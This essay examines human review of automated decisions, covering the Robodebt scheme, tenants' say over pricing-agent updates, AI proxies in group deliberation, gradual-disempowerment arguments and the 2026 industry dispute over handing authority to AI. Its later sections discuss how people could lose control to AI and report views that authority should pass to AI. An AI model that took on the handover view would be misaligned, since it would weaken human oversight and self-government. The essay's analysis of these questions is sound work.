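Training may not solve the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had already had 20 hours of training in using AI. All of them could consult ChatGPT's advice, but for half of the doctors the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on their diagnoses, compared with 85% for the others. Better models make fewer mistakes, but reviewers who have agreed with 200 good rulings in a row might stop watching for a bad one.

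People don't always defer to software more than to a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, and found that participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than a human expert's. Some over-reliance on software may therefore be ordinary deference to confident advice. Agudo and colleagues (2024) had people judge imaginary defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice misled people more when they saw it before making their own judgment than when they saw it afterwards. The reviewer of the floor case should therefore look at the photographs and the repair history and write down her own answer before reading the adjudicator's ruling.

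Green would make an agency show, before it adopts a system, that the system is suitable and that its human overseers can do the job. The public could then examine the agency's case. It seems fair to ask the same of the adjudicator's company. The company could slip cases with known answers into the employee's queue and publish how many of the wrong rulings she stopped. Green's criticism applies less to review on request, because the family brings a specific complaint and perhaps new evidence, so the reviewer has more to check than a ruling that looks fine.

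### A thousand hours a week

An insurer or benefits agency that makes 10,000 automated decisions a week would need 1,000 hours of staff time a week to spend six minutes reviewing each one. That would take 25 people, each reviewing for 40 hours, and six minutes is barely enough to open the file and look at the photographs. An organisation that won't pay for this can review each decision faster and still claim to review them all. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had turned down more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. At that speed, one person could get through all 10,000 decisions in three hours and 20 minutes.

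People who use AI agents have the same problem with their own agents' work. Anthropic found in October 2026 that its non-technical staff would need half their week to read everything their agents produced. The company had already noticed that people sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval. *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes one response: Anthropic's coding agent shows the user a whole plan to approve before it starts. That works for someone directing a task, but it doesn't transfer well to adjudication, because each decision is about a different person, and a reviewer who approves a general approach learns nothing about this family's floor.

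Organisations have to choose which cases to examine. Suppose 5% of 10,000 decisions are wrong, and a proper review takes half an hour and always finds the mistake. The organisation could review decisions when people ask, audit a random sample, or suspend every contested decision until a reviewer has looked at it. In this example, more people contest decisions when contesting a decision suspends it.

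| Per week | Review on request | Random audit | Request with suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 600 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Wrong decisions found | 250 | 10 | 300 |
| Hours of review | 300 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Full-time staff | 7.5 | 2.5 | 25 |

Review on request finds the most mistakes for the time it takes. Like hearings on request, it misses people who never ask. Their cases contain 250 of the mistakes here, and the organisation doesn't learn how many mistakes it is missing.

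A random audit corrects few individual decisions, but it covers people who never ask for a review. After four weeks the auditors would have checked 800 cases and could estimate the error rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. They might also find that half of the mistakes have one cause, such as software that treats a missing photograph as proof of damage. Correcting that rule would prevent 250 wrong decisions a week, as many as all the reviews on request correct. The organisation might not choose the sample honestly, so an outsider should pick the cases.

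Suspending a decision during review matters most when the harm is hard to undo. A refund can repair a wrong deposit ruling, but a family that wins its case after an eviction may find someone else living in the flat. The disadvantage of suspension is delay. If 2,000 cases were contested each week, an organisation with 300 hours of reviewers' time a week could finish only 600 of them, and after ten weeks 14,000 would be waiting. Some people would also contest decisions they knew were right to put off paying.

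Deposit decisions are easier to suspend because a third party can hold the money. In England, landlords must protect most tenants' deposits in an approved scheme, and some schemes hold the money until the two sides agree or someone resolves the dispute. Neither side then gains by delaying, because neither has the money. An organisation could reasonably suspend evictions and benefit cuts automatically, but set a deadline after which the decision lapses if nobody has reviewed it. The organisation would then lose money by hiring too few reviewers. It could review other decisions on request, with a small, continuous random audit.

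### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, an Australian government scheme known as Robodebt demanded money from people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. The benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the software took the tax office's yearly figure and divided it evenly across the fortnights, which is wrong for anyone whose income varies.

Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in total, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned that amount while telling the agency she earned nothing. Michigan's MiDAS system made much the same mistake.

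Before Robodebt, staff often asked employers for payslips when the figures didn't match. Under Robodebt, the agency asked recipients to explain the difference, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the records, it used the average and demanded the money. At one point it was sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many as it had previously handled in a year.

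By law the agency had to establish that a debt existed. If neither side had the payslips, it couldn't do that, so there should have been no debt. Robodebt reversed the burden of proof, so missing payslips counted against the recipient. This also let the government profit when people didn't ask for a review, because any letter they ignored or didn't understand could result in a debt. The landlord's five-centimetre rule for damage would work the same way.

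People could ask for an internal review and then appeal to an independent tribunal. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor on the tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt, and ruled the same way in other cases that year. The government neither appealed nor stopped averaging. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other recipients had no easy way to learn that they had a winning argument. An appeal could cancel one person's debt while the agency kept sending the same letter to others.

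Lawsuits over Australia's Robodebt scheme nearly ended without settling whether it was lawful. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government avoided a ruling by recalculating the debt and telling her that she owed nothing. Later that year, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, it conceded that a debt based on income averaging was unlawful. It had taken her tax refund of about A$1,700 towards a debt of about A$2,750, but her actual overpayment was A$1.48.

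The government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. It repaid the money, and an opt-out class action added A$112 million in 2021. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Some of the harm could not be remedied. Two mothers told a royal commission about sons who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts. The commission's 2023 report called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

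Robodebt's appeals failed most people because nothing forced the agency to apply a ruling to anyone but the person who had won it. A better rule would require an operator that loses on a point affecting other people to publish the ruling and, within a fixed time such as 60 days, either appeal or correct every similar case. The rule would need a limit on how far back the corrections go, because some landlords will already have spent the deposits they wrongly kept. Finding the cases should be easy for an automated adjudicator. If an appeal body held that a missing photograph doesn't prove damage, the company could search a year's 10,000 rulings for that mistake in an afternoon and write to every tenant who had lost money because of it.

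## A say in the rules the agents follow

People caught by Robodebt could appeal against their own debts, but they had no say over the averaging rule that produced them. Tenants have the same problem when someone changes the software that sets their rent. Suppose the following spring, the company behind the landlord's pricing agent updates it, and it starts asking for more rent in all 200 flats. A household can argue that the agent has misjudged its own flat, but it needs a different kind of power to argue that the update is bad, because the update affects everybody's rent.

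### One street, then a whole city

American law draws this line with two tax cases from Denver. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had paved a street and divided the cost among nearby landowners according to how much each plot supposedly gained. Owners could object in writing, but the council confirmed the charges without letting them appear. The Supreme Court held that they had a right to a hearing where they could argue their case briefly and, if necessary, offer informal evidence.

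Seven years later, state officials raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%. One owner complained that nobody had heard its side, but the Court ruled against it in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that when a rule applies to more than a few people, they can't all have a direct voice in making it. Their protection is "their power, immediate or remote, over those who make the rule". *Londoner* was different because it concerned only a few people, each affected on individual grounds.

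The distinction makes sense because an owner in the first case might know something the council didn't, such as that her plot sloped away from the new street and gained nothing from it. In the second case, a single owner had little to add on whether the whole city was undervalued. The 40% rise also applied to everyone, which gave all of Denver a reason to vote against the people responsible.

But Holmes could refuse the owners a hearing because they had political influence instead. The tenants don't elect the landlord or the software company. The Constitution doesn't require a private company to offer tenants a hearing or a vote, but a company that relies on the reasoning in *Bi-Metallic* to refuse them a hearing ought to offer something like a vote.

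Voters don't elect the staff of government agencies either, so in 1946 Congress gave the public a say in the rules those agencies make. A US agency that wants to make a rule must usually publish a draft, invite comments and explain its final choice, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored an important objection. Some tenants also have a say through representatives. New York City's Rent Guidelines Board sets the permitted rent increases for about a million rent-stabilised flats. The mayor appoints two members to represent tenants, two to represent owners and five to represent the public, and the board holds public hearings before it votes. Tenants can speak for a few minutes at these hearings, but the board doesn't rule on individual flats.

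### Where an update falls

Suppose the company runs the old and new versions of the pricing agent on the same 200 flats before installing the update. To keep the arithmetic simple, every flat rents for $1,500 a month.

| Households | Number | Effect of the update | Extra rent per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants for ten years or more | 40 | +8% | $120 |
| Tenants for less than two years | 40 | +1% | $15 |
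| Everyone else | 120 | +2% | $30 |
| Whole building, on average | 200 | +3% | $45 |

Like the 40% rise in Denver, the update raises every rent and doesn't depend on facts about any one flat. It is a rule, though nobody wrote it. The model has apparently learned that people who have stayed for ten years rarely leave. If the landlord had typed "charge long-standing tenants more" into the agent's instructions, anyone allowed to read them could have objected. An update contains no such sentence, and its effects show up only when someone runs both versions and compares them, so tenants can't discuss it sensibly until the company publishes a comparison like this one.

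A retired teacher in the 8% group might complain that she moved in six years ago and that the agent has confused her with the previous tenant. She should get a hearing on that complaint because it concerns the facts of her own case. She might instead argue that nobody should pay $1,440 a year extra for having stayed. A reviewer who agreed could hardly lower her rent without also lowering it for the other 39 households, so that argument belongs in the process where people decide on the rule.

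A rule in general terms can still single out a few people. "Add 10% for any household that has reported the landlord to the city" is worded to cover the whole building, but it might affect only three families. They are too few to win a vote, so there is good reason to treat them like the landowners in *Londoner*. Many US states already forbid landlords to raise the rent in retaliation for such a report.

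Companies update their models often, and if every bug fix needed a vote, few bugs would get fixed. A threshold for consultation would help. For example, the company behind the adjudicator could rerun a year's 10,000 deposit disputes on each new version, and consult landlords and tenants if more than 200 results changed or if the changes mostly favoured one side. Where possible, it should also apply the new version only to tenancies that begin after the update, because a family can't go back and photograph a floor to meet a standard that didn't exist when they moved in.

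### Leaving and complaining

Tenants who dislike the update could leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice", and asked when each makes an organisation improve. Nigeria's railways had puzzled him because they stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who would have complained loudest had switched to lorries, and because the railways could count on public money, they could lose those customers without having to improve.

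Exit works only if leaving is cheap and departures hurt the people who make the rules. Moving costs a household in this building $700, so over one year a rise of less than about $58 a month isn't worth moving for, even if an identical flat is available nearby at the old rent. For 160 of the 200 households, the rise is below that level. The other 40 would save $740 by moving, but they have neighbours they like and children at the local school, which is probably why the agent could ask them for more. If everyone stays, the landlord gains $108,000 a year from the update.

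Hirschman thought loyalty could be useful because people who are attached to an organisation stay and complain when others would leave. But this only works if somebody has to listen to them. If nobody does, their attachment only makes it easier for the organisation to charge them more.

Leaving the platform that supplies the tenants' agents would do even less. If 60 households switched off their agents, the platform would lose at most $9,000 in renewal fees, and the landlord who pays those fees might be glad to face 60 tenants bargaining alone. A household can leave the adjudicator only by moving out, and if the other landlords in the area use the same pricing software, the update raises their rents too.

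Exit is much more effective against a shopping assistant with a monthly fee, because a user can cancel in a minute and the company loses the fee. Even then, an assistant that has spent three years learning what someone likes is hard to give up. A right to take that record to a competitor would make leaving easier, and the company would have more reason to act on complaints because users could credibly threaten to leave.

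Hirschman also noticed that the first people to leave are often the best at complaining. When the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, the state schools lose the parents most likely to fight for improvements. If the one tenant who reads every clause buys herself a better agent, the other 199 households lose their best critic.

### Sending an agent to the meeting

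Complaining takes time, and most people don't have much of it to spend on rules. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, begin with a tenant committee that is deciding on a rent increase while most of the people affected are somewhere else. They built Habermolt, a public website where AI agents take part in group discussions for people who are absent. It works like this:

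1. The agent interviews its user about their views.
2. It writes what it considers worth keeping into a memory, a text file that it uses in every later discussion.
3. On a schedule the user sets, it looks through the open discussions, joins those where it judges that it knows enough, and writes an opinion in the user's name. The user can also send it to a particular discussion, after an interview on that topic.
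4. It reads the other agents' opinions and may propose a statement for the whole group if it thinks an important position is missing.
5. Every agent ranks all the proposed statements, and a voting rule picks the winner.
6. The user can edit the memory, the opinion, the ranking or the statement at any time, and the website then recalculates the result.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the statements in pairs. A statement that beats every other one wins, but sometimes no statement does. Suppose nine tenants' agents rank three statements. "Fix the boiler first" beats "cap the rise at 3%" by seven to two, "cap the rise at 3%" beats "accept 5%" by six to three, and "accept 5%" beats "fix the boiler first" by five to four. When three statements form a cycle like this, the method in effect disregards the narrowest win, so "fix the boiler first" wins.

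By May 2026, the website had hosted 140 discussions, in which 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions. The opinions were suspiciously alike. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the similarity between opinions written from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. *Habermolt* suggests that the model's own view of a topic may be replacing the user's. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete one may already have more unusual views, but neither limitation easily explains the 36 identical openings.

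The interview itself can also sway people's answers. Low and Duys describe a parent whose agent asks about banning social media for children under 15. She leans towards a ban if the agent asks how worried she is about children's mental health, but against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. Whoever writes the interview questions for the tenants could therefore influence the tenants' collective view of the update before any agent ranks anything.

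The builders also compared Habermolt's winning statements with those from nine other methods across ten discussions. Two AI judges estimated how often each user's agent would prefer a method's statement to a baseline statement that a model had drafted in one go from everyone's opinions. The judges also scored how close each statement came to a usable policy.

| Method | Preferred to the baseline, by judge | Usable as policy (1 to 5), by judge |
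|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's ranking | 62% and 93% | 2.2 and 1.5 |
| One model told to be specific | 26% and 87% | 3.9 and 2.9 |

Habermolt's statements were the most agreeable, but much vaguer than those from the model told to be specific. Low and Duys admit that their process is "akin to a popularity contest" and rewards bland statements that nobody objects to. A landlord could sign "rent increases should be fair and clearly explained" without changing anything. The size of the trade-off between agreement and specificity is uncertain, because the two judges disagreed widely about the specific statements, and none of the people being represented rated any of them.

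Of 91 users whose agents the website hosted, only eight ever corrected their agent by revising an opinion. The rest may have been satisfied, but Low and Duys think people don't bother to check when nothing depends on the outcome. They tried emailing each user the position that user was most likely to disagree with, and concluded that getting people to come back is at least as hard as representing them well. A correction also affects only future discussions. If a tenant tells her agent in June that heating matters more to her than rent, everything it has written for her since January stays unchanged until she finds and edits each piece.

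Habermolt gives people more power than most products do to correct what an agent says in their name, and it is a small experiment with nothing at stake. More of the tenants would presumably check if $1,440 depended on it. Still, if a process counts silence as approval, most of the approval it records will come from people who said nothing. It would be safer if the agent asked before taking a position on anything expensive, and if the result showed how many people had confirmed their agents' opinions.

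### One person, one bot

*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) goes much further than Habermolt, whose agents produce a statement that somebody else may or may not adopt. It proposes that every citizen should have an AI agent that votes on every bill, so the agents would make the law. Owners would decide how much freedom to give their agents and could step in on any question. Direct democracy has never been practical in a large country because nobody has time to read all the legislation, but an agent would have time.

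Errors would matter more in such a system, particularly errors that all the agents share. Suppose 52% of citizens support a bill and 48% oppose it. If the agents misread 5% of people on each side, the bill still passes with 51.8%. If they misread 5% of its supporters and none of its opponents, it fails with 49.4%. The similar opinions on Habermolt suggest that such one-sided errors are a real possibility when millions of agents run on a few models. Lavi asks what would still be wrong if engineers had fixed errors and bias.

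Lavi sees three remaining worries. The first is that the public might vote for something reckless, so a constitution would have to make some decisions harder to take. The second is that votes might not stay private. Lavi answers that banks and armies protect their secrets and that people care less about political privacy than they used to. Lavi is too relaxed about this, because a secret ballot also protects people from pressure. A landlord can't punish a tenant for a vote he can't see, but he could demand to see her agent's records. The third worry, which Lavi calls the most pressing, is that powerful people would have to set the system up and then give away their power. Lavi's only answer is that a system nobody develops has no chance.

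### What people get from arguing in person

Even a perfect agent might not preserve everything people gain from deliberating themselves. Low and Duys accept that much of the value of deliberation lies in the process, because people sharpen their views and learn civic habits by arguing. A critique in Communications of the ACM makes a similar objection to the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements for groups to agree on. The critique argues that disagreement and emotion help people understand one another's values, and that mutual respect requires people to deal with each other directly. A ground-floor tenant may change her mind about the boiler if she hears a neighbour describe putting her children to bed in their coats, but probably not if her agent hears it for her.

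Low and Duys reply that they want to give people a say where bringing them together has cost too much. If 12 of 200 households would come to a meeting, agents for the other 188 add views that nobody would otherwise have heard. But some of the 12 will also send an agent once they can, and the meeting loses the people who made it worth holding. This seems to be a reason to keep the meeting and let agents contribute to it, for example by collecting questions from people who can't come.

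Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, make a similar distinction. They want citizens to have agents that help them think through decisions, shield them from surveillance and manipulation, and assert their rights against companies and governments. Community groups that lack staff could use agents to speak up. But Lazar and Cuéllar would not let agents replace people in settling a shared agenda or making collective decisions. If an AI proxy speaks for a minority that would otherwise be left out, the other participants still haven't had to include the people in that minority.

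The argument about decisions is the most persuasive part. People who lose a vote have little reason to accept the result unless they can see how they lost. Anyone can follow a show of hands. Habermolt's voting rule is also simple enough to check by hand, but a model produces the rankings that go into it, and an ordinary citizen couldn't check those even with full access to the software.

### Institutions that no longer need people

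Everything so far assumes that a formal say, once people have it, is worth having. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a reason to doubt this. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments, economies and cultures serve people's interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, for example by voting or boycotting, and partly because these institutions can't run without human work.
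3. If AI does the work, institutions lose that reason to serve people, and votes and boycotts become weaker too.
4. Where an institution already gains by harming people, AI will help it do so more effectively.
5. The damage spreads, because a company that has grown rich from AI can use its money to influence laws and public opinion.
6. People could therefore lose nearly all influence over what happens to them, without any AI system ever seizing power.

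The argument depends mostly on its second step. Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, which gave them reasons to provide schools and extend the vote. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which can ignore their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might end up in the same position. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI systems to work out which laws to pass and even what the law was.

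Human staff are also a check. A building manager told to evict a family in January might refuse or delay, and an AI agent probably wouldn't. Lazar and Cuéllar have the same worry about presidents and armies, since officials who can say no have often restrained leaders who wanted too much.

If the argument is right, it applies to every power in the definition of standing. The tenants could have notice, hearings and a seat on a rent board, and still lose all of it in ten years because nobody with power needed them any more. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, claims to estimate how long such a loss would take. In a simulation, people's capacity to govern fell past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. Adding both ways to contest decisions and guaranteed attention to long-term problems delayed this only to 25 to 35 years. These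 dates depend on the assumptions in the equations, so they aren't a forecast. Sahoo proposes requiring human deliberation for some important decisions even when AI would decide better, because people who stop practising lose the ability.

### Reasons to doubt the argument

Some critics reply that people can have power without working, because they can own things. Retired people live on savings and pensions, and nobody thinks the economy has disempowered them. If people owned shares in AI companies, or governments taxed those companies and passed the money on, everyone could live that way. But ownership depends on courts and governments that will enforce it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that asking the state to share out the wealth makes people depend on the state just as it has less reason to listen to them.

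The comparison with oil states is also uncertain. Norway has been rich in oil for half a century and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. It was a democracy before it found the oil, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. But Norway still taxes its people heavily and needs them to run nearly everything, so its example doesn't show what would happen in a state that didn't need its citizens' taxes or labor.

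Loyal AI systems may do less to help people stay in charge than some hope, because the landlord has a loyal agent too, and it is probably stronger than the tenants' agents.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI progresses without interruption while people lose power bit by bit. This seems odd, because millions of people who were losing their incomes would probably strike, riot or elect someone who promised to stop it while they still had the vote. The outcome might be better or worse than a slow decline, but people would notice it.

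The last objection concerns speed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that how fast AI changes society depends more on people and organisations than on AI's abilities. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers. A hospital or a court can't hand over its work the day a better model comes out, so people have time to write rules while it prepares.

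This objection is a good reason to doubt any short timetable. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only that change continue in the same direction, even if it is gradual, and institutions that change slowly are also slow to write protections. A landlord can install a pricing agent in an afternoon, while the EU has just postponed its main duties for high-risk AI by more than a year. The objection is strongest for courts and public agencies, which change slowly and answer to voters. It gives much less reassurance to people dealing with a private company that can switch software whenever it likes.

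### Putting people back into the rules

*Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’* (Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça, 2026) starts from the idea that algorithms are institutions because they set the terms on which people deal with one another. An AI agent is both an institution and a participant in those dealings. A landlord's pricing agent, for example, sets limits on what a tenant may ask for and then bargains with her within them.

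Almeida and colleagues want humans to define and record each agent's objectives, so that someone can trace a decision back to a person. They also want humans to lead the audits. They think the usual remedy of adding more software, such as automated monitors that watch the agents, further excludes people. For the building, their proposal would mean a dated entry stating who approved the update and what it was supposed to achieve. If the entry read "increase revenue from tenants unlikely to move", the retired teacher would know who had approved that goal and could take the dispute to them.

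Human auditors can't read every ruling and message the agents send, but they could choose what to test and decide what counts as a failure while software did the searching. Almeida and colleagues would also spread authority over many local bodies that try out different rules, instead of relying on one regulator. They mention GovAI, an Australian platform on which public servants develop and test AI tools under controlled conditions. Local bodies know local problems, but a landlord who owns buildings in 30 cities could easily outlast most of them in a dispute.

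*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. The same method could work in one building. Twelve tenants, chosen by lot and paid for two evenings, could read the comparison of the old and new versions, question the company and vote on the update. Unlike 200 busy households, they would have the time and a reason to study the update.

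A simple draw has about a 6% chance of including none of the 40 long-standing tenants, so the organisers should reserve some places for them. The group would also need the power to delay the update, or at least to make the landlord answer in writing. Without either power, the group would give tenants no more influence than the comment page does, and it would cost more to run.

### The dispute among AI leaders

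In November 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public about how much authority people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reportedly argue that refusing becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they decide worse.

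Rival executives took the other side without naming Anthropic. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will replace people as the driving force in society. He told a Harvard audience that people share this view because they think the takeover is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

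Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that handing governance to AI is "a terrible idea" and that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He has mixed views on letting AI carry out whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and would accept limits on AI that builds more powerful AI. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans. Anthropic added that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, and Axios stood by its report.

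Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Outsiders can't know what executives privately think. Publicly, Amodei and Altman both reject letting AI govern, and their companies sell agents that take over more and more work.

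Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task is useful, but it is harder to apply than the example of driving a car suggests. Deciding whether a family's radiator warped a floor looks like a task. But if the same model decides 10,000 such disputes a year, the way it treats a missing photograph becomes the rule for everyone who rents, and an update can change that rule overnight. No one would have deliberately handed over governing power, but people would still hold it only if someone they can vote out, or at least overrule, had to approve the update.
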